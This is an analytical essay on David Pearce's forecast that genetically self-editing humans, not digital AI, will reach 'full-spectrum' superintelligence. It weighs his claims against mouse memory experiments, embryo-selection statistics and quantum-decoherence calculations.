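# David Pearce's Biointelligence Explosion and Full-Spectrum Superintelligence

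## What Pearce forecast and what he means by full-spectrum superintelligence

In a 2012 book chapter, the British philosopher David Pearce forecast that superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, will come from living organisms that repeatedly rewrite their own genes. He calls this the biointelligence explosion. Pearce is best known for *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), a manifesto for using biotechnology to end suffering in humans and other animals. He also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted using technology to enhance humans. The forecast is part of his programme to end suffering, as he expects the gene editing that raises intelligence to remove the biology of suffering as well.

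Pearce was adapting an idea from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual tasks would therefore design better machines than humans can, those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Pearce quotes Good's passage in full in his 2024 slides, *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 volume that contains Pearce's chapter, Eden, Moor and colleagues describe the resulting "intelligence explosion" as a runaway series of self-improvement cycles, in which each generation of software minds appears sooner than the one before.

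Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky have since become the people most often associated with this prospect, and they disagree about what happens to humans. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, extrapolates from the exponential growth of computing power and expects a rupture in human history around 2045. He expects people to merge with machines, through implants that link brains to software and eventually by scanning their brains and running themselves as programs ("uploading"). Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects no merger. He thinks software that can copy, edit and debug itself will improve over months, days or possibly minutes while human brains stay as they are, and that humanity probably won't survive unless somebody has already worked out how to make such a system safe. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) calls Kurzweil's scenario "fusion",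 Yudkowsky's "replacement" and his own "co-evolution".

### The self-editing loop

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) forecasts that co-evolution will start slowly. Parents will screen embryos, then choose gene variants for their children, and eventually commission designed embryos. This is germline editing, because children inherit the changes and pass them on. Smarter children will grow up to design smarter children, which is already a kind of recursive self-improvement. But each cycle lasts a human generation, and Pearce expects the gains to take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, which he says is not a singularity.

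The speed has to come from somatic editing, which changes cells in a living body. Someone who edits her own brain cells doesn't have to wait for a child to grow up. She feeds genetic data into narrow AI (software that is good at particular tasks), simulates a change, and keeps adjusting and re-simulating it until the result looks good. Then she makes the edit. If it works, she starts the next one as a slightly better designer, probably with better software. Early rounds change single genes, and later ones change clusters, then hundreds of genes along with the machinery that switches them on and off. Only a few of these "biohackers" would have to work directly with the three billion letters of human DNA. Everyone else would use user-friendly editing tools, much as people use a computer without writing machine code.

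In Pearce's example, you add an extra copy of GRIN2B, a gene for a receptor involved in learning, because extra copies made mice learn better. The mice also seem to have become more sensitive to pain, so you insert a variant of a second gene, SCN9A, that raises the pain threshold. The two changes may interact with each other and with everything else in your genome, and the combinations multiply with every further edit. Pearce answers that "you'll have heavy-duty computer software to help".

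Much then depends on that software, because a fast loop has to replace most testing with simulation. Pearce admits that randomised trials of such edits in long-lived humans would take decades, and that good trials may be impossible anyway, since everyone except identical twins is genetically unique. In a reply printed with Pearce's chapter, the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh argued that finding out whether an edit improves you or introduces faults would require simulating a whole human being in a simulated world, and that steady gains in computing speed won't produce a machine that can do it. He also pointed to the 1980s, when engineers built robots in layers, testing the low-level behaviours before adding higher ones. Each new layer caused errors in the layers beneath until the debugging overwhelmed the project. Self-edited genomes could fail in the same way. The objection seems right about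 the speed of the loop, since even biohackers who skip the licensed trials have to wait to see what an edit does to them.

In the 2020 chapter, Pearce directly answers the complaint about slowness. He concedes that self-enhancement looks "intuitively too slow" beside digital progress, and that the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, came to only three points a decade. He then borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. On this view, better AI gives people better editing tools, which give them better minds, which they use to build better tools. Pearce adds that humans and chimpanzees are genetically close, so small edits might have very large effects.

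In the undated slide deck *An Organic Singularity*, Pearce only asks whether the proportionality thesis holds for organisms. In the 2020 chapter, he predicts that events will vindicate it. Even if he is right, the thesis covers how well each generation designs the next, not how long an edited brain takes to grow, rewire and learn. Software largely avoids that delay because a new version can run as soon as it is ready. The chimpanzee comparison suggests that powerful small edits exist, but it gives little help in finding them.

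Pearce argues that AI won't leave its users behind, because people can incorporate whatever digital systems can do. Chips in the body and brain would supply formal knowledge on demand, so each advance in software would also be an advance for the person who carries it. He therefore expects "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement". This explains why humans would gain from AI, but not why a sufficiently capable AI would need humans. For that, Pearce relies on his belief that digital computers are "digital zombies", machines that behave intelligently and experience nothing, and on a definition of superintelligence that requires experience.

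### Six criteria

Full-spectrum superintelligence is Pearce's term for a mind that far exceeds humans in understanding both formal structure and subjective experience. He lists six requirements for it and calls the list provisional and incomplete. Most of the everyday examples here are not Pearce's.

1. Phenomenal binding and world-simulation. The brain processes colour, shape and motion separately, yet a person sees one red ball rolling across the floor. Pearce regards perception as a simulation of the surroundings that the brain runs almost in real time. People with akinetopsia, or motion blindness, show how disabling it is when part of the binding fails.
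2. A unified self. When you smell smoke and hear a child crying, a single subject has both experiences and acts on them together. A personal computer, for Pearce, is an aggregate of algorithms plus an operating system, and there is nobody there to be intelligent.
3. Perspective-taking. To plan a surprise party you have to track what the guest believes, what her friends know, and what she will suspect if they go quiet.
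4. A measure of importance. Some people can name the weekday of any date in history. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture. An intelligent mind can tell which feat matters more, and Pearce complains that IQ tests leave this judgement implicit. His own candidate for the measure is the pleasure-pain axis, the scale from agony to bliss, though he allows that what matters is "hugely contentious".
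5. The exploration of other states of consciousness. A lucid dreamer knows that she is dreaming and can reason and solve problems inside the dream. Pearce wants that competence extended to every possible kind of experience, including kinds that no creature has yet had.
6. Formal intelligence. This is the rule-following, mathematical and linguistic ability that IQ tests score, such as completing a number series or proving a theorem. Pearce calls it "autistic" intelligence and considers it necessary for science but insufficient for full understanding.

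Pearce grants that faster computers clearly speed up formal intelligence, and the history of computing since the 1940s supports this. He finds the picture "murkier" for the other five.

Binding, a unified self and the exploration of conscious states all presuppose experience, at least as Pearce describes them, so a machine that feels nothing fails half the criteria on his list by definition, however well it performs. Pearce is aware that definitions of intelligence are stipulative. Elsewhere in the chapter he accepts the ordinary one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and by that standard a zombie might do very well. He defends his list by arguing that experience is an objective feature of the natural world. In his view, an agent with no access to it would be missing something as basic as the second law of thermodynamics, and he thinks it absurd to call such an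 agent superintelligent.

### The superintelligent bat

The requirement to explore other states of consciousness is the strangest item on the list. Pearce explains it with an example adapted from Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" He imagines bats that have evolved opposable thumbs, grammar and advanced science but still perceive the world mainly through echolocation. He asks how a human could understand such a mind or measure its intelligence.

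Someone wearing a sonar headset that turned echoes into images or tones would still be seeing images or hearing tones. To grasp the concepts of echolocating bats, Pearce argues, she would need neurons and neural networks equivalent to theirs. He acknowledges that many philosophers disagree. Coarse-grained functionalists hold that the right abstract organisation is enough for the experience, whether it is built from silicon or cells. Pearce thinks only rigorous self-experimentation could decide between the two views.

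Pearce treats the bat as an easy case because natural selection has already put echolocation to use in a fellow mammal. Researchers could in principle re-engineer their own brains to experience it, compare notes and work out a shared vocabulary. But he supposes that most possible states of consciousness have never carried information for any creature, and there are no words for them. He imagines a tribe of people blind from birth, one of whom takes a drug that produces visual experience and becomes convinced that it is profoundly significant. His companions are excellent reasoners, but they conclude that he is babbling, and logic alone could not have shown them that they were wrong.

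The fable slightly favours the drug-taker, because its readers already know that sight reveals the world, whereas nobody knows whether an arbitrary altered state does. Pearce anticipates this objection and answers that such states need explaining whether or not they track anything outside the mind, since they are themselves part of nature. This makes his route to superintelligence easier to understand. If understanding an alien experience requires having it, and having it requires rebuilding the nervous system, then gene editing is a research tool as well as a way to raise test scores.

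### Hedges, and the later versions

Pearce is more cautious than his subtitle, which describes "recursively self-improving organic robots" bootstrapping their way to superintelligence. He writes that his argument for biological minds keeping their lead over machines "isn't decisive". People could program or train AI systems for their own manipulative ends. He also thinks it safest to stay agnostic about whether autonomous robots will ever match the human ability to model the world and other minds, since nobody understands how conscious minds are possible.

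Pearce's timescales are harder to reconcile. In 2012 he expected home gene-editing kits to cost very little by the end of the next decade, or about 2030, and expected software that could monitor and edit every gene across the brain later this century. Yet he calls timescale "the biggest problem" with biological cures for human hostility. He expects most religious and traditional-minded people to refuse enhancement for themselves and their children, and thinks messy political compromise is "probably unavoidable for centuries to come".

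An explosion this century is compatible with centuries of compromise only if it happens among a small group. Pearce describes roughly that, since he expects biohackers to work outside ethics committees and official licensing. But a few superintelligent people would then share the planet with billions of unedited people who still had nuclear weapons. Pearce himself warns that cataclysmic wars may come before any of his remedies.

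The printed chapter of *The Biointelligence Explosion* is the better source for tracing how Pearce's views developed, because he last updated the web text in 2016. The web text calls the gene-editing technique CRISPR "a gamechanger", but the printed chapter doesn't discuss CRISPR, so the original forecast did not depend on it. A sentence proposing a laboratory test of his theory of consciousness also appears only online. The web text omits the printed prediction that classical digital computers will never be conscious in any non-trivial way, but Pearce had not abandoned it, since it reappears in the online text of his 2020 chapter. That text is dated "2012, last updated 2026", so it is risky to date any single sentence in it to 2020. In it, Pearce also cautions that we aren't entitled to claim that only an organic brain could be a unified subject of experience, because a mature non-biological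 quantum computer, centuries or millennia from now, might be one too.

In the 2024 slides, Pearce extends the thesis to large language models such as ChatGPT. He says they are zombies, like any other classical computer, even though AI will soon surpass unenhanced humans in speed, memory and capacity to learn. He describes full-spectrum superintelligence as the sum of zombie artificial superintelligence, neurochips and "supersentient, genetically rewritten biological minds". He defines artificial superintelligence there as hypothetical software that radically surpasses all humans in most or all intellectual tasks. Such software would be a far more powerful assistant than the narrow AI that helped the biohacker he described in 2012 choose her next edit, although he was already writing then of "narrow-spectrum" digital superintelligence on chips.

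A year later he sounded less impressed by the prospect. In an interview with Sussan (2025) in *Transhumanism 2025*, he called himself an "AGI/ASI sceptic". AGI is software that matches humans at most or all intellectual tasks, and ASI is software that far exceeds them. He said he was as overawed as anyone by the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but that digital zombies were "awesome toys" and not forerunners of superintelligence. He predicted that people with neurochips will be able to do everything the zombies can do and much more. He acknowledged that his belief in biological superintelligence is "very much a minority current" among transhumanists. In 2026 he told readers to believe his claims about digital zombies only if and when an experiment bears out his theory of how brains produce unified minds.

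## What biological experiments show about raising intelligence through genes

Pearce's sample edit, the extra copy of GRIN2B, comes from a real experiment. In 1999 Joe Tsien's group at Princeton announced a strain of mice that learned and remembered better than normal ones. The animals became known as "Doogie mice", after the teenage doctor in the television series *Doogie Howser, M.D.*

### The Doogie mouse

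GRIN2B codes for NR2B, a component of the NMDA receptor, which is found at the junctions between brain cells. The receptor opens only when a signal arrives from one cell while the receiving cell is already active. It therefore detects coincidences, which many neuroscientists regard as a basic step in forming a memory. Receptors containing NR2B stay open longer than those containing a related component, NR2A. Rodents make less NR2B as adults than when they are young. Tsien's group suspected that this decline was one reason adults remember less well than the young, so they gave mice extra copies of the gene that were active in the forebrain after birth.

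Flinn (2016) describes tests comparing Doogie mice with normal mice in *Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory*. Mice sniff unfamiliar objects more than familiar ones. A day after seeing an object, both groups still recognised it, but after three days only the Doogie mice did. The Doogie mice also remembered for longer which cage and which tone had come with an electric shock, and they lost the fear sooner once the shocks stopped. In a pool of cloudy water, they found a hidden platform faster in the third and fourth sessions, before the normal mice caught up. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009) reported in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* that extra NR2B improved memory in rats too.

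In 2001 Tsien's group ran a second experiment, which Flinn finds more interesting than the first. For two weeks, half of the mice spent three hours a day in a large box with toys, tunnels and a running wheel. Afterwards, the normal mice from the box did as well as the Doogie mice on fear memory. At recognising objects, they matched the Doogie mice kept in plain cages, and only Doogie mice that had also been in the box did better. NR2B in the normal mice from the box had risen by 250%.

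The gene made a real difference, but toys could produce much of the same effect. Laboratory mice live in very dull surroundings, so an edit that lifts a bored mouse to the level of a stimulated one might do much less for a person who has spent fifteen years in education. The tests measured memory, which is only part of what Pearce means by intelligence.

### The second edit

Pearce's worry about pain goes back to the 2001 paper *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*. Wei, Wang and colleagues injected Doogie mice with two substances that cause inflammation, and the mice reacted more strongly than normal mice did. The two groups did not differ in tests of brief, acute pain. The extra NR2B was in two pain-related areas of the forebrain and not in the spinal cord, which suggests that the edit changed how the brain handles lasting pain without changing the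 incoming signal.

Pearce's remedy targets pain signals before they reach the brain. The gene SCN9A codes for a sodium channel that helps sensory nerves outside the brain fire, and people without a working version feel no pain. His biohacker inserts a "low pain" variant into the nerve clusters that serve the body and face, then makes the cells overproduce it. If this worked, it would offset her stronger reaction to a swollen knee, but it would also dull acute pain, such as from a hot pan, which the first edit had not affected.

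It also might not work. Al-Allaf, Abduljaleel and Athar (2025), in *Deciphering the Structural and Functional Effects of the R1150W Non-Synonymous Variant*, review the best-known common variant of SCN9A. The version linked to more pain accounts for only about 10% of copies in the population, so most people already have the "low pain" one. Making more of a channel that helps pain nerves fire could even increase pain. The evidence on the variant is also inconsistent. Carriers rated heat and cold as more painful in one study, yet two patients who could feel no pain carried the supposedly painful version. *The non-synonymous SNP, R1150W, in SCN9A* found no association between the variant and chronic widespread pain.

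Heimann, Lötsch and colleagues (2013), in *Linkage between Increased Nociception and Olfaction via a SCN9A Haplotype*, note that mutations which reduce the channel's function dull smell as well as pain.

Each correction can interact with every earlier edit. Ten edits make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Testing edits one at a time can miss these interactions. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) describes a case in which researchers improved learning in mice by putting an overactive form of a gene called H-ras into their brain cells. A mutation in a second gene had no measurable effect on learning by itself, but it eliminated the H-ras improvement.

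### Why human intelligence is harder to edit

The Doogie mouse is one of many mutant mice with enhanced memory. Lee lists more than forty such lines, although most genetic changes of this kind impair the brain. Some changes that improve memory can also harm it. Deleting a gene called Gcn2 helped mice learn a water maze but made them worse at remembering where they had received shocks. A short burst of the protein p25 improved memory, while long exposure damaged it.

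These experiments delete a gene outright or greatly increase the amount of its product in the brain. Ordinary differences in human intelligence come mostly from thousands of variants with tiny effects, plus some rare variants with larger ones. Nobody has found a common variant that affects human intelligence as strongly as extra NR2B affects mouse memory. To get a large effect while staying within normal human variation, a gene editor would have to change hundreds of sites, and would first have to know which ones.

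Polygenic scores don't reliably provide that knowledge. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many variants, but many of those variants are only markers. They predict the trait because people usually inherit them together with nearby DNA that affects it. A marker is good enough for choosing between embryos, since an embryo that has it probably has the cause too, but editing the marker alone doesn't change the trait. *Superbabies*, an essay on genetic enhancement, cautions that even if we could edit hundreds or thousands more genes at once, it might not be worth doing.

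Another concern is pleiotropy, which means that one variant affects several traits. The developers of a recent commercial genetic score for cognitive ability compared it with twenty psychological traits in American children. Higher scores mostly went with better outcomes, such as fewer symptoms of ADHD, and they found no increase in autistic traits. But these children had ordinary combinations of genes, so the results don't show what would happen if editing gave someone far more of the favourable variants than any person has ever had.

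### What embryo selection can do now

Selection avoids the need to know causes. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), reads their DNA and scores them, and the parents choose one. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then both working on the future of AI, modelled how much this could raise IQ. The expected gain is

k × s × r

Here k is the expected advantage of the best of n embryos, measured in standard deviations, and is about 1.54 for ten embryos. The spread of genetic values among siblings, s, is about 7.5 IQ points in their model, and r is the correlation between the score and those genetic values within a family. With a perfect score (r = 1), the best of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 points.

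Comparing siblings within a family matters because it separates the direct effects of genes from advantages that families share, such as money. A score can reflect both, and *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies mixed them up.

A current r can be calculated for the score that the American company Herasight sells. The figures come from a reply in the discussion below *The practical guide to superbabies* (2026), an enthusiastic account of the industry by the pseudonymous writer GeneSmith. Without a score, an embryo's eventual IQ has a standard deviation of 10.6 points around what one would expect from its parents. Knowing the Herasight score reduces that to 9.3, so the part that the score predicts has a standard deviation of √(10.6² − 9.3²), or about 5.1 points. Dividing by 7.5 gives an r of 0.68, and the expected gain from ten embryos is 1.54 × 7.5 × 0.68,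 or 7.9 points.

Sceptics get lower numbers. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the within-family accuracy of published IQ scores at 4.9% of the variance, and the most that any score of this type could reach at 14%. Those percentages refer to test results, so they need converting before they go into the formula. (Take the square root, then divide by √0.5, because the model attributes half of the variation in IQ to additive genetic effects.)

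| Score | r | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Herasight's | 0.68 | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Sceptics' upper limit | 0.53 | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Published scores | 0.31 | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |

Herasight's number is above the supposed upper limit mainly because it is corrected for noise in a short test. When Herasight tried its commercial score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings, the within-family correlation with a short reasoning test was 0.36, or about 13% of the variance, which is just under the limit. But a test lasting a few minutes is a noisy measure of ability, and correcting for the noise raises the correlation to 0.46, which would make the gain about 7.5 points. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about ability rather than a score on one short test. But Herasight keeps the full method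 secret because it sells the product, so outsiders can't rebuild the score and check the result.

Embryo selection has clearly improved. Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, calculated that using the best polygenic score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would add about three IQ points. GeneSmith now estimates a gain of 4 to 10 points, depending on the parents' ancestry and the number of embryos. Ten healthy embryos is optimistic, since *Superbabies* puts the typical yield of an IVF cycle at about five. The chosen child's IQ could still easily be ten points above or below the prediction, and the children selected so far are too young to show whether the predictions are accurate.

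The embryo-scoring service that includes IQ costs about $50,000. Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, call the technology dangerously underregulated.

### Generations and cycles

A gain of eight IQ points per generation would benefit a family, but it is slow for an intelligence explosion. If parents have children at 25 to 30, it comes to about three points a decade. This matches the Flynn effect, whose pace Pearce conceded looks too slow beside digital progress. Even if every generation made the same gain, a hundred-point rise would take more than three centuries, which fits his estimate that germline change will take hundreds of years or more.

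In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight treats lab-made eggs as a priority because the number of embryos limits what selection can do. But even a hundred embryos would raise the gain only from about 8 points to 13. Selecting embryos over several generations in the lab would help more. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of picking the best of ten might add as much as 65 points. However, the genetic scores might stop working for embryos so different from the people whose data built them. The resulting child would also still need about twenty years to grow up before designing anything.

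Pearce's scenario requires adults to edit their own genes, and there is little experimental evidence on this. Doctors can now edit genes inside a living patient. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated an infant, KJ Muldoon, for a life-threatening metabolic disease with three doses of an editor they had built for his particular mutation in about six months. But the target was a single mutation in the liver, which readily absorbs the particles that carry the editor through the blood. The brain has a barrier that keeps most such particles out, and it contains tens of billions of neurons. Many of the relevant genes also have much of their effect while the brain is growing, so changing them at age thirty may do little.

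No published study shows that somatic editing has raised anyone's intelligence. Anomaly thinks editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away", and Pearce's loop needs many rounds of such editing in adult brains.

### Nourbakhsh's objection and Pearce's answers

Nourbakhsh wrote his commentary before any of this editing was possible, but better editing tools don't remove his objection, which is that a complex system has more possible states than anyone can test. In his example, engineers whose whole job was to make sure the Toyota Prius's brakes never failed still missed a fault that appeared only when a particular vibration met a particular combination of hardware and software. A human being has vastly more states than a car and wasn't designed by engineers.

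He adds that self-editors would need tools that programmers rely on, such as a debugger that could isolate part of the brain without causing a loss of consciousness, and a way to restore the last stable version of themselves. Genome-editing software provides neither. He expects biohackers to spend their time undoing side effects, as robot builders did in the 1980s. He calls the simulator that would spare them this work the "Everything Engine" and says it is made of "Unobtanium".

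Nourbakhsh jokes that because biohackers will also control their own moods, they could make themselves blissfully happy even if the new version of themselves is mediocre and full of bugs. This is a serious problem for Pearce, since someone who has edited away pain and distress has lost two of the signals that might show an edit has gone wrong.

Pearce has partial answers. His user-friendly editing tools would make up for a lack of skill, but the difficulty is knowing what an edit does. A menu can offer an edit called "better memory" only if somebody already knows its effects, and the SCN9A example suggests that these are easy to get wrong.

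Pearce's appeal to AI modelling is stronger. Software can learn from the genomes and medical records of millions of people, and it doesn't have to simulate a whole person to be useful. Nourbakhsh asks for too much, since doctors test new drugs without an Everything Engine. Embryo selection doesn't need one either, because every embryo is an ordinary mixture of two genomes that have already produced living adults. Nourbakhsh's objection gets stronger as edits move further from anything found in nature, as Pearce wants them to, because there are eventually no records to learn from. Pearce also suggests running the simulations on quantum supercomputers, but faster hardware won't help much while the biological knowledge to put into the model is missing.

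Finally, Pearce points out that ordinary reproduction is already "an unpoliced genetic experiment", and that nobody would exist without it. He admits that one could instead conclude that people shouldn't reproduce. The argument does show that it would be unfair to demand zero risk from gene editing. But nearly all of a baby's variants come from a parent who lived to adulthood with them, while no adult has lived with a novel set of three hundred edits. The comparison therefore justifies selection, and perhaps cautious edits that copy common healthy variants, far better than it justifies unrestrained self-experiment.

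### How AI-focused thinkers rate the biological route

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought biological enhancement could probably produce at least weak forms of superintelligence, and that cleverer humans would speed up other research, including research on AI. But he expected it to be slow, because children take decades to mature, and he thought machines had a far higher ceiling. Brain cells signal slowly and the skull limits how many can fit, whereas a computer can be as large as a warehouse. Experiments since then support his view that enhancement would be slow, but they provide little evidence about the biological ceiling because nobody has come near it.

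Yudkowsky now actively favours making humans smarter. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and his colleague Nate Soares call for an international halt to developing superhuman AI. They see human enhancement as one of the more promising uses of the time a halt would provide, since much smarter people might work out how to build such AI safely. The idea is familiar enough in their circles that one reader of GeneSmith's guide objected to its title, arguing that "superbabies" should mean children who might be clever enough to solve that problem.

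GeneSmith doubts there is time, calling it "quite unlikely" that the children will grow up before somebody creates digital superintelligence. Another participant in the discussion rejects the whole purpose, saying that reproductive genetics is for parents and children and has nothing to do with AI.

Pearce and Yudkowsky therefore recommend some of the same research for nearly opposite reasons. Yudkowsky wants enhanced humans to make machines safe. Pearce thinks the greatest underlying threat to sentient life comes from "conserving human nature in its present guise", and he sees the enhanced humans themselves as the superintelligence. His forecast doesn't depend on a halt. But with a biological route this slow, it can be right only if digital machines can't become superintelligent in his full sense, however fast they improve.

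## Whether superintelligence needs a unified conscious mind

Pearce thinks digital machines can't become superintelligent in his full sense because nothing in them could ever be a unified subject of experience. He makes this argument in several essays and interviews.

1. Human experience is unified. You see one rolling red ball, and a single self sees it along with everything else.
2. Separate parts that merely send each other signals form an aggregate, however many there are and however well they connect. Pearce argues that 1.3 billion Chinese minds could never become a single subject of experience, "irrespective of their interconnections".
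3. Brains do produce unified experience, so neurons can't just be separate parts exchanging signals. They must briefly share a single quantum state.
4. Digital computers are classical, meaning that their parts stay separate and each holds a definite 1 or 0.
5. Digital computers therefore have no unified experience.
6. Something without experience can't investigate experience, or understand why agony matters.
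7. Full-spectrum superintelligence requires that understanding, so no digital computer can have it.

The China example, though initially persuasive, doesn't settle whether separate parts can form a mind, because a brain also consists of about 86 billion separate cells. Someone who had studied only single neurons would probably deny that they could add up to a mind. Most neuroscientists take the brain as proof that separate parts can form one, while Pearce concludes that the brain's parts can't really be separate.

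Pearce explains a further reason most plainly in an interview with Vinding (2021), *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*. Suppose every 1 and 0 in a computer had its own tiny "pixel" of experience. Running the program faster or making it more complicated wouldn't combine the pixels into a unified mind. If one appeared anyway, nothing in physics would have led us to expect it, which Pearce regards as akin to magic. He admits that nobody knows whether minds can emerge at some level of abstraction in a computer. His confidence depends on physicalism, the view that physics leaves out nothing in the world.

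Many physicalists would say that a mind is what the brain's parts do together, much as a traffic jam is just cars. Pearce can fairly answer that a traffic jam doesn't have a point of view. This is a real puzzle with no agreed solution, but it doesn't follow that the solution is quantum.

### The quantum step

In quantum physics, an object can be in a combination of states at once, called a superposition. For example, an atom can be in a superposition of two places. Contact with the surroundings quickly destroys the coherence that a superposition depends on, a process called decoherence. Pearce proposes that when you see a ball, the neurons handling its colour, shape and motion enter a shared superposition, and that this is why you see one ball.

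Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long such a state could last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions enter through its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would therefore have a million ions in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell, about 10 nanometres apart. Other ions and water molecules constantly collide with them, and one collision is enough to fix which side an ion is on. A single ion's superposition would last roughly 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Since any one of the million ions can spoil the whole state, the neuron's superposition would last only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas the brain's own processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second.

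Pearce's 2012 chapter gives Tegmark's figure as 10⁻¹³ seconds, which was his estimate for microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells where Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff locate consciousness. Pearce's theory is about whole neurons, for which Tegmark's estimate is ten million times shorter. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski disputed the microtubule figure in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, but *Quantum Models of Mind* notes that all three agreed with Tegmark about neurons. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology*, a 2007 review by two physicists, also found large-scale coherence in the brain very implausible.

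In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, an essay setting out his theory, Pearce accepts that superpositions spanning the brain last less than 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. He suggests that experience is a very rapid sequence of these states, like the still frames of a film. You don't notice events on that timescale. In his account, signals from your eyes select which states the brain produces next, and in dreams the brain produces them without those signals.

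Tegmark's calculation doesn't rule out the states, but it makes it hard to see what they could do. In 10⁻²⁰ seconds light travels about three trillionths of a metre, a small fraction of the width of an atom. Nothing in a colour-processing neuron could affect a motion-processing neuron before the frame ended, and any quantum link left from earlier contact between them would already have decohered.

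Critics therefore expect the superpositions to be random noise. In *David Pearce on the "Schrodinger's Neurons Conjecture"*, Pearce (2016) answers with "quantum Darwinism", the physicist Wojciech Zurek's account of how some quantum states survive contact with their surroundings while others vanish. Pearce thinks intense selection of this kind in the brain could favour superpositions that represent the world usefully. But he needs the process to preserve some superpositions, whereas Zurek's process eliminates superpositions of large objects and leaves ordinary, definite states.

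Superposition is also a poor match for binding because it combines alternatives, such as a neuron firing and the same neuron not firing. Seeing a red ball requires redness and roundness together, and they aren't alternatives. Entanglement, in which two objects share a state that neither has alone, looks like a better candidate. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, a 2024 paper with a theory close to Pearce's, uses entanglement to explain binding.

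Pearce's case for superpositions in the brain assumes that quantum mechanics applies to everything without exception. In that case, computer chips contain fleeting superpositions too. Pearce replies that coherence alone isn't enough for a unified mind, and that natural selection has given the brain's superpositions a function. But then the important difference between a brain and a chip is how their states are organised, which is close to what his opponents believe.

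### The test nobody has run

Pearce proposes an experiment that could prove him wrong. Researchers would grow a network of neurons in a dish, train it to recognise several inputs, and record which neurons fire together for each one. They would then look for superpositions lasting less than 10⁻¹⁵ seconds using interferometry, which detects the patterns that superpositions produce when their components overlap.

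Pearce predicts that experimenters will find superpositions involving exactly the neurons that fire together when the network recognises an object. Only that match would support his theory, because standard quantum mechanics already predicts some interference. The theory would be false if they found no interference where quantum mechanics predicts it. If the superpositions involved a random assortment of neurons, his critics would be right about the noise.

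Nobody appears to have run the experiment, and Pearce doubts that anyone will. In *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, Pedalino and colleagues (2025) demonstrated interference in sodium clusters of more than 7,000 atoms. Scientific American's *Largest-ever 'superposition' supersizes Schrödinger's cat* describes clusters 8 nanometres wide in superpositions of locations 133 nanometres apart. The University of Vienna's *Record in Quantum Macroscopicity* gives the record mass as just over 175,000 daltons (a hydrogen atom is about one). The body of a neuron is billions of times heavier and has to stay warm and wet to function.

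So far, the only evidence for Pearce's quantum step is the puzzle he introduced it to solve. Scientific American's *Experiments Prepare to Test Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness* describes a related study that is looking for quantum effects in fruit flies and lentil-sized clumps of lab-grown brain tissue. A positive result would make quantum theories of mind more respectable, but it wouldn't establish the match Pearce predicts.

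### Organisation or material

Functionalists hold that a system with the right organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of. Chalmers, whose proportionality thesis Pearce borrowed, is the best-known defender of this view. *The Singularity*, his reply to critics of an earlier paper, describes replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon copies until none of the brain is biological, while the person behaves normally throughout.

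Suppose her experience faded along the way. The sunset would look fainter and fainter to her, but she would still believe and insist that it was as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds this too strange to believe, and concludes that a brain and a machine that functions identically are "on a par with respect to consciousness". He grants that the argument isn't conclusive, because something strange can still be possible.

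Pearce has to deny that the silicon copies could do the neurons' job. If binding needs quantum states, and binding affects what people do, then a brain full of classical chips should malfunction. The patient might lose the ability to see motion or more than one object at a time. This answer is consistent, and it means his theory makes predictions about observable abilities as well as hidden feelings. If binding is as useful as he thinks, machines that lack it should be noticeably bad at something.

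The neuroscientist Randal Koene takes the functionalist side in *Embracing Competitive Balance* (2012), the chapter printed after Pearce's. He holds that the experience of being is entirely the brain's processing of activity. He therefore proposes whole brain emulation, scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run the same processes on a computer. In 2012 he thought the necessary projects could be finished within a few decades. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, still call an emulation plausible. If Pearce is right, the copy might talk like the original for a while, but it would not be a conscious subject.

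In his chapter, Koene mostly assumes, rather than argues, that processing is sufficient for experience. But he usefully distinguishes emulating a brain from imitating its behaviour. Fifty different programs could all keep a dishwasher at the right temperature, so a correct temperature doesn't tell you which program is running. Similarly, a chatbot that talks like a person needn't work like one. Chalmers's argument doesn't apply to chatbots, because a language model isn't a neuron-by-neuron copy of anyone's brain.

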